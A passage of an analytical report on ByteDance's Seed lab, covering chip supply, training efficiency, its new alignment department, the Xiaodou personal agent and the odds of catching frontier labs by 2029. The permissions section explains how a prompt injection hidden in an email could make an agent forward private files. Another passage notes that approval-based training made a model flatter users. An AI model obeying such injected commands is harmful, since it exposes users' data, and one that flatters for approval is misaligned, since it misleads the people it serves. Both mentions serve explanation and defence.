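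Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800, so it qualifies for review. Sellers must still meet conditions, including independent testing in the United States and a limit on sales to China of half the volume sold to American customers. The newer B300 scores far above 21,000. In October, Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) confirmed that Nvidia could not sell the B300 to Chinese buyers and that the H200 remained subject to case-by-case review.

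This leaves the RTX PRO 5500, a professional workstation card that complies with the rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million at about $11,400 each. Nvidia has told customers it can't guarantee it will fill these orders. One of Reuters' sources said buyers might receive only 5% to 10% of what they ordered, which would give the three companies 150,000 to 300,000 cards, worth $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion. Another said Nvidia could make at most three million cards in 2027 for the whole world, while orders from China alone had passed six million.

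Buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need, so the $35 billion is a better guide to demand than to future computing power. The cards are also poorly suited to pre-training, in which thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly. Workstation cards generally lack the very fast links that data-centre chips use for this. They are better suited to answering users' questions or generating synthetic text, where small groups of cards can work separately. If ByteDance moved that work onto RTX cards, it could free its better chips for training.

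Beijing, as well as Washington, could block a plan that depends on American chips. In September China's industry ministry asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others to report how many of the Nvidia chips they planned to buy, and signalled that it could allow some purchases, according to AsiaOne's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026).

### Computing abroad and Chinese chips

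ByteDance can avoid some of these limits by renting chips. Because its headquarters are in Beijing, the export rules stop it from buying Nvidia's best chips, even for a data centre outside China, but they have not stopped a foreign company from buying the chips and selling ByteDance access over the internet. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud on plans to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia.

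A B200 peaks at about 2.2×10^15 operations a second, so at 30% efficiency a cluster of that size could train a model with 320 billion active parameters on 20T tokens in less than three weeks, or on 200T tokens in about six months. If ByteDance gets this capacity and uses it for training, export controls alone would not prevent a 10-trillion-parameter model. But ByteDance would depend on the cluster's foreign owner and on American politicians, some of whom want to extend the controls to remote access.

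Chinese chips would give ByteDance a more secure supply. Feng reported that by May the company was spending a larger share of its chip budget on them, to reduce political risk and meet Beijing's wishes. Zhu said that ByteDance pre-trained its open-weight Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips, and that the experience would help it do larger training runs on the next generation.

Seed-OSS shows that ByteDance can pre-train a substantial model without Nvidia chips, but the run was small by current standards. Training 36 billion parameters on 12T tokens takes about 2.6×10^24 operations, a fifteenth of what the model with 320 billion active parameters would need for 20T tokens. Seed-OSS also isn't a mixture of experts, so it avoided the heavy traffic between chips caused by sending each token to a few experts out of hundreds. Zhu did not name the chips or say how efficiently they ran. He said only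 that Chinese chips *may* provide key support for large-scale training in future, which suggests that ByteDance doesn't yet rely on them for its main models.

### Getting more out of each chip

Zhu said that a company with less computing power than its rivals can reach the limit of what is possible only if it uses that power much more efficiently than they do. His examples include a training system and two changes to the model's design.

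The training system, MegaScale, reduces the time that chips spend waiting for data, for each other or for repairs. Engineers measure this with model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' theoretical peak that goes into useful work on the model:

MFU = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) / (number of chips × peak operations per second)

ByteDance's MegaScale system (Jiang et al., 2024) trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 Nvidia chips and reached an MFU (the share of the chips' peak computing capacity used for the model's calculations) of 55.2%. Megatron-LM, a widely used open-source system, reached 41.2% on the same job, so MegaScale was 1.34 times as fast. It processed about 2 million tokens a second. ByteDance also used MegaScale for a production run lasting several weeks, in which it recovered from failures more than 100 times. MegaScale is the strongest of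 Zhu's examples because it was tested at a realistic scale. However, the chips were from Nvidia's 2020 generation, and the model was dense. For mixture-of-experts models, ByteDance built a successor, MegaScale-MoE, which trained a 352-billion-parameter model on 1,440 newer chips 1.88 times as fast as Megatron-LM.

Hyper-Connections changes how information moves through a model. In an ordinary network each layer adds its result to a single running stream:

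x_(l+1) = x_l + F(x_l)

Here x_l is what layer l receives and F(x_l) is what the layer computes from it. With Hyper-Connections, the network keeps several parallel streams, typically four. Each layer reads a weighted mixture of the streams and writes its result back to each with a different weight. The streams also exchange information, and the network learns all these weights during training. *Hyper-Connections* (Defa Zhu et al., 2024) tested the design on a small mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, about 1.3 billion of them active. The model needed only about 280 billion training tokens to reach the loss that the standard design reached after 500 billion, so it learned 1.8 times as fast.

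An improvement like that would be enormous at full scale, but the experiment used only a ten-thousandth of the computation needed to train a model with 320 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. DeepSeek, a ByteDance rival, later tried the design on a model with 27 billion parameters and found that training became unstable. The learned mixing could amplify signals by a factor of up to about 3,000 as they passed through many layers. DeepSeek got the design to work at that size by restricting the mixing weights to keep the signals from growing out of control, which added 6.7% to training time.

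The Ouro models reuse the same layers, so they can do more computation without more parameters. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained versions with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens, and found that they matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters on many tests.

Looping mostly saves memory. Passing a token four times through 2.6 billion parameters takes about as much computation as passing it once through 10.4 billion, which is close to the size of the models Ouro matched. Looping could help ByteDance serve users from cards with little memory, but would do less to cut the cost of training. The researchers also found that looping improved how the models used their knowledge but did not increase how much they could store, so it is unlikely to fix Seed's weakness on factual tests.

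The newest of these experiments comes from Zeng Yan's team. Their Cola2 model uses a method from video generation to plan a passage in compressed form, then turns the plan into words. Each planning unit stands for two tokens on average, so the planning network processes a sequence half as long. In theory, this also halves the network's main computation and cuts the computation for comparing every unit with every other to a quarter. 钛媒体's commentator called the paper a roadmap for the 10-trillion-parameter model, but the team trained Cola2 on only 346 billion tokens, and nobody has reported that the large model will use the method.

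ByteDance has published most of this work, so it cannot expect to keep the advantage to itself. VeRL, its open-source software for reinforcement learning, has become a standard tool. OpenAI and Anthropic can read ByteDance's papers but keep their own methods secret, so the comparisons with Megatron-LM show only that ByteDance trains more efficiently than a company using ordinary open-source tools, not whether it is more efficient than the frontier labs.

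### Wu Yonghui and the researchers

Wu Yonghui spent nearly 17 years at Google, where he worked on search, machine translation and the Gemini models, before taking over Seed's basic research in early 2025. According to 雷峰网, he spoke individually to more than 100 of Seed's core researchers and found talented people whose groups worked badly together. Some teams met only once every three months. Wu moved them to monthly meetings, had them share data and code, and divided research into long-term exploration, work on the next generation of models, and delivery of the current one. Zhu, who led Seed when ByteDance founded it in 2023, began reporting to Wu in October 2025.

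ByteDance had often let several teams work on the same problem and backed whichever did best. This worked less well for a large language model, because data, algorithms and hardware have to fit together in one training run. In August 2026 Seed created four units whose heads report directly to Wu. One handles pre-training data and another handles reinforcement learning. Qin Yujia leads the unit for post-training in office work, programming and agents, and Zhu leads the one for post-training in conversation. 钛媒体 linked this reorganisation to the shortage of computing power, which made duplicated projects harder to justify.

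钛媒体's *张一鸣的10万亿参数大模型* (2026) wrote of about 2,000 Seed researchers at the July meeting, but Bloomberg and Leiphone both gave the usual figure of about 1,000 later in the year. ByteDance's Top Seed programme has offered some new PhD graduates salaries of at least a million yuan (about $140,000) since 2024, and IT之家 reported that Seed's researchers and engineers get equity on better terms than staff in other departments.

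Some staff have left despite the pay. Jiang Lu, who came from Google to work on video, left for Apple in 2025. Gu Quanquan left in June 2026 and later described how the team debated technical proposals for months before returning to the original plan. In November 钛媒体's commentator wrote that Zhou Chang, the former Alibaba researcher who had run Seed's image and video generation, had also left. Leiphone found conflicting reports about his plans and no proven link with the reorganisation. Some turnover is normal when every lab is hiring, but slow decisions like those Gu described do more harm when the next training run may occupy most of the available chips.

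Zhu said that ByteDance hasn't invested in any developer of general-purpose models, because it must concentrate its resources to find out what the largest scale can do. Alibaba, by contrast, had put about $800 million into Moonshot by 2024 for a stake of about 36%. A sum like that is small beside $70 billion, so saving money is a weak reason not to invest. Saving computing power is a stronger reason, since AI start-ups often want chips or cloud credits from their investors. The decision also means that if Seed's large model fails, ByteDance will own no share of a Chinese rival that succeeds.

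### The safety and alignment department

On 13 October 2026 Seed told staff it was creating a department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Alignment means making a model behave as people intend and within safety limits, and preparedness means getting ready for dangers that stronger models may bring. Yan Lin runs the department and reports to Wu. Its first members came from Seed's Responsible AI team and part of its Chat team, according to DoNews. The Paper described Seed as the first frontier AI lab in China with a separate department for this work, which other Chinese developers mostly leave to their general compliance staff.

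The department will write rules for how models should behave, train models to follow them, test their safety, build safeguards and monitor risks after release. It will focus on agents, which can do damage through their actions as well as through bad answers, and on preventing models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Reports differ on whether ten is the number of core researchers Seed has recruited for the department or the number it was looking for. *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reported in October that Seed was looking for ten, in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. IT之家 wrote in November that Seed had recruited about ten. The transferred staff are additional, and ByteDance has not said how many there are. Seed also promised the department computing power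 and other resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams, which is unusually generous if it keeps the promise when chips are short.

Nobody outside ByteDance knows whether the department can delay or block a release. 华尔街见闻's *字节Seed单设安全部门* noted that the company had not disclosed whether the new staff take part in release reviews or can demand further tests. Yan reports to the person responsible for finishing Seed's 10-trillion-parameter model. Anthropic publishes a policy that ties specific levels of ability to specific safeguards. Seed has promised to work with outside researchers and independent testers, but it hasn't announced any such thresholds or said what tests the 10-trillion-parameter model would have to pass.

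## Spell, Xiaodou and the place of a personal agent in the plan

On 24 November 2026, ByteDance opened Xiaodou, a personal agent under its Doubao brand, to invited users. A personal agent is software that does everyday tasks for one user over time, with a memory of that user and access to other services. Zhang had reportedly presented a plan for such a product at the November meeting.

### How a personal agent differs from ByteDance's other products

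A chatbot answers a question and then waits for the next one. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), an Associated Press story, uses email to explain how an agent differs. A chatbot can help draft a reply to a colleague, while an agent could in theory receive the colleague's message, work out what the user would want to say and send the reply.

Both run on a language model, but an agent's software puts the model in a loop. It gives the model the user's goal, notes from earlier conversations and a list of tools, such as a calendar or a search engine. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model selects the next step. The loop ends when the model outputs a message that the task is finished or a question for the user. A personal agent can also start a loop without being asked, at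 a set time or when something such as a price changes.

ByteDance has four products that people could easily confuse.

| Product | Opened | For whom | How it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 2023 | the general public | mostly answers in a chat |
| Doubao phone assistant | preview December 2025, consumer version September 2026 | owners of certain Nubia phones | operates the phone's apps |
| Doubao Work | August 2026 | companies and office workers | edits documents, operates a browser or computer |
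| Xiaodou | November 2026 | one person | uses connected accounts, works in the background |

The phone assistant first appeared on the Nubia M153, an engineering prototype built with the phone maker ZTE. The consumer version came out on the Nubia NaviX Ultra and focuses more on stability and daily use, according to 卜.

Doubao Work handles longer office jobs. It can collect information, fill in forms and compare documents across several programs, and it can move a long task to a cloud computer so that it continues after the user switches off their own. In September it added an agent for whole teams, which ByteDance renamed "AI Colleague" on 3 December. This agent has its own staff identity, and the employer approves it and sets its permissions, 凤凰网科技 reported. With a personal agent, the user makes those decisions, and one program may combine information about the user's sleep, shopping and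 job.

### Muse, the product ByteDance is following

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 for people aged 18 and over. Users message it in its own app or WhatsApp. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, it can send emails, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate, for example to sell a car for more or lower a bill. It keeps working after the user closes the app, and returns to the user when something changes or it needs approval. It also makes suggestions based on things the user mentioned only once, such as a friend's dietary restrictions before a dinner party.

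Each user gets a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer in Meta's cloud) that holds the agent, a browser and the user's data. A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same machine and must approve everything Muse sends to the internet. When Muse buys something, the payment company Stripe can generate a single-use card number so the seller doesn't get the user's real card details.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts by 21 October (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Veiga dates the launch to August, but Meta announced it on 8 September, so Muse reached that number in about six weeks. That is fast, but people who set up an account may not use the agent every week, and Meta could advertise Muse to the 3.64 billion people who use its other apps each day.

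Muse has a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Zuckerberg expects it to earn more per user than Meta's apps, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026). *Mark Zuckerberg predicts Muse will become a "personal superintelligence" for billions* (Fried, 2026) reports that Meta presented the Muse Charm, a handheld device for a keychain, in September and plans to put Muse into smart glasses.

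Muse is an encouraging example for a company with a weaker model. At launch it ran on Muse Spark, which Meta called its most capable model. In October Zuckerberg described Muse Wonder as Meta's "first frontier model", which implies that Muse did not start out on one. Meta may have since switched Muse to the newer model, so the older one may not have attracted all 10 million accounts.

### From Spell to Xiaodou

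ByteDance began working on a personal agent before Muse came out. Insiders told Caixin that a project code-named Spell started in April as a continuation of the phone assistant (*字节、腾讯紧跟Meta Muse 急推个人AI智能体*, 2026). The phone assistant's team led it, and staff had been testing it internally since that month. *ByteDance’s Doubao reportedly preparing personal AI agent* (Wu, 2026) gave the same starting date. 卜 retold a Sina Tech report in which a source said that ByteDance kept Spell private partly because it was busy releasing the phone.

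Muse's launch made the project urgent. 大厂日爆, a news outlet cited by 凤凰网科技, reported that Doubao's product teams were told over the Mid-Autumn Festival in late September to quickly rebuild a product to compete with Muse. A trial version was to be in internal testing by 30 September, 22 days after Muse's launch. The word "rebuild" suggests that ByteDance did not want to release what staff had been testing since April. The exact deadline comes from only one outlet, but Caixin's sources also described a rush before the National Day holiday, which starts on 1 October.

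At that point the Spell project and Doubao's chat team became jointly responsible for the product, which combined the phone team's knowledge of how to make software act for a user with the chat team's user base. Meanwhile, Tencent launched LightVela, a cloud assistant that people can reach through WeChat, in late September, though it was still a trial for developers in October, according to 凤凰网's *消息称字节、腾讯加速个人AI智能体研发，追赶Meta Muse* (2026).

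On 11 November came Bloomberg's report that ByteDance would release a Muse-like assistant within weeks. Xiaodou opened 13 days later.

Xiaodou is very probably the Spell product, though neither ByteDance nor any outlet that covered the launch has confirmed this. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly tests standalone Doubao personal assistant app* (2026) had described a personal assistant tied to Doubao that would become a separate app, and Xiaodou matches that description. The timing also fits, and ByteDance had little reason to prepare two such apps at once. If the September account of a rebuild is right, however, Xiaodou may share little with the version that staff tested in April.

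It is also unclear which model runs Xiaodou. National Business Daily (每经网), Beijing Daily (北京日报) and 紫牛新闻, the news service of the Yangtse Evening Post, published nearly the same sentences about the launch within two hours. The wording almost certainly came from Doubao, so the articles are a good guide to what the company chose to announce. None of the three named Spell or a model. As a Doubao product, Xiaodou most likely runs on a Seed model, but Doubao Work and ByteDance's programming tool TRAE have both offered models from other companies.

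### What Xiaodou can do so far

Xiaodou covers looking up information, schedules and to-do lists, local services, shopping and returns, health reminders, and office help. 凤凰网科技 found three subscriptions on its App Store page, at 68, 200 and 500 yuan a month (about $9.50, $28 and $70), with discounts for paying annually. Invited users get a free allowance, which grows if they bring in friends. Doubao calls Xiaodou exploratory and plans to move its abilities into the main Doubao app over time.

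The company's demonstration video shows how Xiaodou is meant to combine memory and action. 紫牛新闻's *豆包个人AI助理产品“小豆”开启邀请制公测* (2026) describes the video most fully. Xiaodou remembers when the user opened a bag of cat food, estimates how much is left and asks whether to buy more. If the user agrees, it places the order and sets a reminder for the next month. In other scenes, Xiaodou sends a document before a 4 p.m. deadline and turns a plan to lose 8 kilograms in three months into daily calorie records and step reminders. It can also phone restaurants, hotels and shops, but not private individuals or numbers outside China.

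Xiaodou's performance outside the video has been mixed. *全网一码难求，豆包小豆究竟咋回事* (2026) describes a two-day trial by the technology blog 科技狐. The reviewer asked Xiaodou to call two restaurants about a reservation. Staff at the first hung up when they realised an AI was calling, and nobody spoke at the second. Xiaodou then reported what had happened and gave the reviewer the phone numbers to call. A better language model would not obviously have helped with either call.

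Xiaodou's unprompted help worked better. It detected poor sleep in the reviewer's watch data and offered to remind them to go to bed earlier. It found a missed parcel collection in their text messages. When the reviewer had only logged in and granted permissions, it also recommended add-ons for a truck-driving game that they followed mainly on another video site and had seen only occasionally on Douyin.

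That recommendation shows ByteDance's advantage over a start-up. A new assistant usually needs weeks of use to gather any information about its owner, while Xiaodou can start with years of Douyin viewing history and Doubao conversations. This data helps most with taste and shopping. It reveals much less about someone's work, such as which contract they need to send on Monday, and for that Xiaodou depends on customers using Feishu, ByteDance's office software.

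### What it takes to plan a trip

Planning a business trip tests more of an agent's abilities than setting a bedtime reminder. ITBear's *小豆开启邀请制公测* (2026) describes a test in which someone told Xiaodou only that they were going to a robotics conference in Ma'anshan, a city in eastern China, the following month. Xiaodou looked up the venue, compared transport, recommended nearby hotels and moved on to buying a ticket. ITBear does not identify the tester. It reports in its summary that Xiaodou completed the purchase, but in the article itself only that Xiaodou reached that stage. The example still helps separate the model's work from that of other companies' systems.

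| Step | What the model has to get right | What it needs access to |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the request | which conference, which dates, what to ask | the conversation and stored notes |
| Find the venue | telling this year's announcement from last year's | web search |
| Check the diary | noticing a clash | Feishu or the phone's calendar |
| Compare transport | weighing price, time and connections | railway and airline systems |
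| Choose a hotel | applying the user's habits and budget | Douyin or a travel site |
| Book and pay | the right name, date and amount | the sellers and a payment service |
| Watch for changes | deciding which changes matter | the same sellers, over several weeks |

The early steps depend most on the model. "Next month" doesn't specify the dates, and an agent that finds the previous year's conference page will plan the rest of the trip around the wrong week. Errors accumulate as on any long task, but with only seven steps, a model that gets each one right 97% of the time would still complete 81% of such trips without a mistake.

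A confirmation screen lets users catch some of the remaining errors. Most people would notice a ticket for the wrong day before paying, but not that the agent had missed a better train. Seed's weakness on factual tests also matters less here than in a chatbot, because the agent can look up the timetable instead of remembering it, though it still has to recognise which source to trust.

Access is closer to all or nothing. If the railway's booking system refuses automated purchases, even the best model can only tell the user which train to book. Better models can get around some obstacles, for example by using a website designed for people when no direct connection exists, but a company that objects can block that too. For simple trips, ByteDance might gain more from one agreement with a travel company than from several extra points on a reasoning test, though a trip with three colleagues,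 a visa and a cancelled flight would depend much more on the model.

ITBear proposes testing agents by repeating the same tasks with misleading documents, contacts with similar names, fully booked hotels and last-minute date changes. This would be far more informative than a single smooth demonstration because it would show how often an agent asks for help, how often it makes a wrong purchase and how well it recovers.

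### Permissions and private data

An agent needs permission to act, and the type of action matters more than the app. Within Feishu, for example, reading a document is much less risky than sending it to a client. ITBear therefore recommends separate approval for reading, organising and sending, and for viewing a price, filling a basket and paying. Muse users can already let it read email without letting it send any. Xiaodou asks before it buys, and users can change or pause its tasks, but the launch reports do not describe its permissions in as much detail.

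The 科技狐 reviewer could connect Xiaodou to location, contacts, calls and text messages, as well as to Douyin and Feishu. Text messages are especially sensitive because banks and websites use them to send login codes. An agent that reads every message to find parcel notices can also read those codes unless its designers filter them out. China's Personal Information Protection Law requires separate consent for sensitive information, including health and location data. Contacts and messages also contain information about other people, who haven't agreed to let the agent use it.

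Outsiders can also try to give an agent instructions. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides a command, such as "forward the user's private files", in an email or web page. The model reads the command as part of its task and may follow it. The danger is greatest when an agent can see private data, read text from strangers and send information out. A useful personal agent does all three. Meta's Sentinel defends against this because Muse would still need approval to send anything, even if it followed a hidden command. None of the launch reports mentions a similar second layer in Xiaodou, though ByteDance may have one it has not described.

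Meta promises to keep users' conversations away from its advertising systems. Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* that this is only a policy until Meta releases a planned version that encrypts the user's data with a key Meta does not hold. ByteDance's position is more awkward because Xiaodou's recommendations depend on Douyin, which earns money from advertising and shopping. The 科技狐 reviewer thought it acceptable to trade data for better help if users understand and control the exchange. That condition is reasonable, but it requires users to know which service supplied each memory and to be able to delete it.

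### Apps that shut agents out

ByteDance learned from its phone assistant how quickly other companies can block access to their apps. The preview version read the screen and tapped buttons as a person would, so it needed no agreement with the companies whose apps it operated. Within days of its launch in December 2025, users reported that WeChat was logging them out when the assistant used it, and companies behind shopping, payment and banking apps also objected. ByteDance removed the assistant's ability to operate WeChat and restricted its use in financial apps and some games.

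The other companies had both security and commercial reasons. Automated control of a banking app is a security risk because a thief could also use the software to tap "confirm". A shopping company loses advertising and impulse purchases when an agent visits in place of a person. Amazon raised similar questions in the United States when it sued Perplexity in November 2025 over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon's site for users.

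Xiaodou relies more on accounts that the user connects openly. This makes it harder for another company to accuse it of accessing its service covertly, but that company has to provide the connection. For the 科技狐 reviewer, Xiaodou could watch the price of a computer mouse only in Douyin's own shop. Alibaba and Tencent have little reason to help, since they are building agents too. ByteDance may have the better model of a user's tastes, but Tencent has better access to the user's daily life because it controls WeChat, where many Chinese users keep their conversations and pay their bills.

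Common technical standards could make connections easier. A Caixin headline from 9 October reported that Meta and other companies were drafting a protocol for personal agents. But a protocol only determines how two systems communicate once both owners want them to, so it wouldn't oblige a rival to give Xiaodou access.

### Whether an agent could pay for larger models

An agent could help ByteDance catch up by earning money, but subscriptions would have to become very popular to cover a meaningful share of the company's spending. If 1% of Doubao's 200 million daily users paid 68 yuan a month, they would bring in about 1.6 billion yuan a year, or $230 million. That is about 0.3% of the $70 billion ByteDance has considered spending in 2026. If 10% paid, the total would still be only $2.3 billion.

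Commissions could bring in more. An agent that reorders cat food every month from Douyin's shop would earn ByteDance a commission on purchases that might otherwise have gone to Alibaba. The commission would also give ByteDance an incentive to have the agent favour Douyin's shop over a cheaper one, which is a problem for an assistant that users are supposed to trust with their money.

The cost of serving an agent is harder to avoid than the cost of a chatbot, because an agent runs even when nobody is talking to it. Suppose it checks on its user 40 times a day and reads 10,000 tokens of messages, notes and calendar entries each time. It would read 12 million tokens a month, which would cost $6 at OpenRouter's listed price of $0.50 per million for Seed2.1 Turbo. That is most of a $9.50 subscription, before counting the tokens the agent writes. ByteDance's own costs are presumably below that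 price, but free users pay nothing toward them.

For all of Doubao's daily users, the same habits would require 80T tokens a day. With a model that has 50 billion active parameters, the computation would be:

2 × 5×10^10 × 8×10^13 = 8×10^24 operations a day

This is more than the 6×10^24 operations needed to pre-train a model of that size on 20T tokens. It would occupy about 310,000 chips around the clock if each managed 3×10^14 useful operations a second. Reusing calculations for unchanged text might remove nine-tenths of the work, and a smaller model could handle many of the checks, but even 31,000 chips would be a serious commitment for a company that is short of them. The limited number of invitations suggests that ByteDance is being careful, although companies often run small public trials for other reasons.

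So for Seed, the financial argument for the agent is fairly weak. ByteDance is shorter of chips than of money, and a popular agent would compete with its training runs for those chips.

### Whether it could keep users in the meantime

A personal agent could also keep people with ByteDance while Seed is behind. Someone who has spent two years teaching Xiaodou their habits, contacts and plans would have to start again with a competitor, so they might stay even if the competitor's model were somewhat better. On this view, ByteDance's model in 2027 only has to be good enough to keep users until the company has a frontier model.

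The argument depends on people using the agent often enough to build up a memory worth keeping. Muse's accounts show that many people will try an agent, but not that they will keep using it. The argument also depends on users forgiving mistakes, and they may be much less patient with an agent that buys the wrong train ticket than with a chatbot that gives a poor answer. Xiaodou's early users came largely from Doubao. Moving them from one ByteDance app to another would add few new customers, though it could stop existing ones from going to Tencent.

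OpenAI and Anthropic do not officially offer ChatGPT or Claude in mainland China, so an agent that kept Chinese users would mainly protect ByteDance from Chinese competitors. That could preserve the money and political support for a long research effort, but it would not by itself bring Seed closer to the American labs.

### Whether real tasks would improve Seed

An agent can help improve a model most directly through feedback. When a user gives an agent a task, the software can record the request, every tool the agent used, the results and what the user did next, such as accepting a suggested train journey, changing it or abandoning the task. Developers can train a later model on the successful records, turn the failures into new tests, or reward a model during reinforcement learning for choices that users accepted.

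There is good evidence that this can work. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes a programming editor, described using data on which suggestions people accepted to retrain the model that suggests a user's next edit. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. But Cursor's task was narrow, and it learned within seconds whether a user had accepted a suggestion. A person who uses an agent to plan a trip may discover its mistake three weeks later at a hotel, and may never report it.

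Training on user approval can also reward the wrong behavior. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. A personal agent trained only on approval might learn to word its confirmation requests persuasively, or to avoid giving reminders that people need but dislike.

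Xiaodou would generate a lot of data, but it would be of limited use for pre-training, which was Zhang's main complaint. If a million people gave Xiaodou five tasks a day and each task produced 10,000 tokens, the records would total about 18T tokens a year, about 50% more than ByteDance used to pre-train Seed-OSS. Nearly all of that would be web pages, tool results and the model's own writing. If users typed 50 tokens per task, they would contribute only about 0.09T. The records would be valuable for post-training, where a few hundred thousand good examples can change how a model behaves, but they would not replace trillions of tokens of varied text.

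They would also come from the wrong kind of work. Seed trails Claude most clearly in programming and long professional tasks, while Xiaodou's users ask about parcels, restaurants and sleep. Training on such requests can teach a model to use tools reliably and ask questions at the right time, which long tasks also require, but cannot teach it to repair a large program. Doubao Work, whose users work in finance, medicine, education and ordinary offices, is a better source, though their employers may refuse to let ByteDance train on the records.

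ByteDance's history suggests that having many users is not enough to produce a leading language model. Doubao's popularity has not made Seed one, and Anthropic leads in coding with a much smaller consumer audience. A company also needs difficult tasks, a way to tell whether the work succeeded, and permission to use the results. Meta lets Muse users opt out of having their interactions train its models. The reports on Xiaodou's launch give no equivalent rule, so it isn't known how much of its data could reach Seed.

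Zhang may not have had this feedback in mind. Retellings of Bloomberg's story place the agent and the 2029–2030 date in the same November meeting, but do not quote him on how one would lead to the other. He may have seen the agent as a step towards better models, or as a product ByteDance needed because Meta had one.

Doubao Work shows that a ByteDance product can do well without the best Seed model, or perhaps without Seed at all. After three months it had more than 8 million daily users and over 2 billion yuan (about $280 million) in annual recurring revenue from companies, according to figures ByteDance gave 凤凰网科技 and other outlets in December. Its customers can choose outside models such as Kimi, and ByteDance has not published how much of the work each model does. If customers moved their hardest tasks to Kimi, Doubao Work could keep growing while Seed received less of the experience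 it needs most, because Seed may not train on Kimi's answers.

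## Whether 2029 or 2030 is a realistic date

None of the accounts of the November meeting gives Zhang's reasons for naming 2029 or 2030. The argument below is a reconstruction based on his other reported remarks and Zhu Wenjia's December talk, and Zhang may have had other reasons.

1. Seed trains on far less data than OpenAI and Anthropic do.
2. A shortage of data limits what a model can do.
3. ByteDance will not fill the gap by distilling its rivals' models.
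4. Building up its own data, computing capacity and know-how will take about three years.
5. OpenAI and Anthropic will not pull further ahead in the meantime.

There is good evidence that Seed is short of data and that ByteDance has ruled out distillation. These facts explain why ByteDance is behind, though nobody outside the companies knows how large the gap is. Whether it can catch up by 2029 or 2030 depends on how long it takes to build what it lacks and how far OpenAI and Anthropic advance in the meantime, both of which are much harder to judge.

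### What ByteDance could do in three years

If ByteDance needs three years, it would probably spend most of them improving the quality of its synthetic data rather than generating enough of it. Generating 1,000T tokens, which Zhu estimates would yield 100T usable ones, would take about three months on 43,000 chips. A better model writes better training text, so Seed would have to improve the data over several generations of models. If each generation takes nine months, ByteDance has time for four before the end of 2029.

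Chip supply is harder to schedule because ByteDance can't speed up American export licences or Nvidia's deliveries. A delay in either would postpone large training runs, no matter how much money the company had.

Know-how may take ByteDance the longest to acquire. In the speech that 王 published, Zhu said that by the second half of 2024 the frontier labs had already seen the value of test-time compute, or letting a model compute for longer before it answers. AI then improved at coding faster than ByteDance had imagined. Zhu's account implies that ByteDance was late to recognise two of the most important developments of the past two years, a delay that more chips would not have prevented.

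Some know-how also comes only from large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses improvements that help little in small experiments but a lot in large ones. In its hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A lab that can seldom afford a large run may discard such an idea after a disappointing small test. The lab may also pursue an idea that works in small tests but fails in larger ones. DeepSeek, for example, found that ByteDance's Hyper-Connections became unstable in a larger model.

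Three years gives ByteDance time for about four large training runs. That is a plausible minimum for catching up, given that ByteDance lost about three months to an unstable run in 2025. It could easily take longer, since one failed run would use up a quarter of its attempts.

### The arithmetic of catching up

Suppose ByteDance was 12 months behind at the end of November 2026. This figure is an assumption, because nobody has measured Seed's overall lag. The best Chinese models trail by roughly three to seven months, and Seed probably trails those models.

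To draw level at the end of 2029, 37 months later, ByteDance would have to make 49 months of progress: the 12 it lacks and the 37 that the leaders will add. It would need to advance about 1.3 times as fast as they do, on average, for three years. For a lag of L months and a period of T months, the sum is:

required pace = (T + L) / T = 1 + L/T

| Lag in November 2026 | Level at end of 2028 | Level at end of 2029 | Level at end of 2030 |
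|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.16 | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| 7 months | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.14 |
| 12 months | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.24 |
| 18 months | 1.72 | 1.49 | 1.37 |

The extra year between 2029 and 2030 matters little compared with whether ByteDance can progress faster than the leaders. It apparently did not in 2026, since Liang told staff in August that the gap had widened.

If the leaders doubled their pace now, they would make 74 months of progress, measured at their old pace, in the next 37 months. ByteDance, which is 12 months behind, would have to make 86 months of progress in the same time, or 2.3 times the leaders' old pace. That is only 1.16 times their new pace, but ByteDance would have to double its own speed just to stop the gap from growing.

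Even this may be too optimistic. If the leaders had already doubled their pace a year ago, a 12-month lag would equal 24 months of progress at the old rate, and ByteDance would need about 2.6 times the old pace to catch up in time. If the leaders' pace doubled every year until the end of 2029, a follower that stayed exactly 12 months behind would see the gap in ability grow more than eightfold. Nobody has shown that such growth can last three years, but the example shows why a steady lag in months doesn't guarantee that a follower stays competitive.

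### How fast OpenAI's pre-training is improving

OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of pre-training loss on 22 November (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). He conceded that it would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. The record covers 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain calculated the sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to it, with a break in February 2026.

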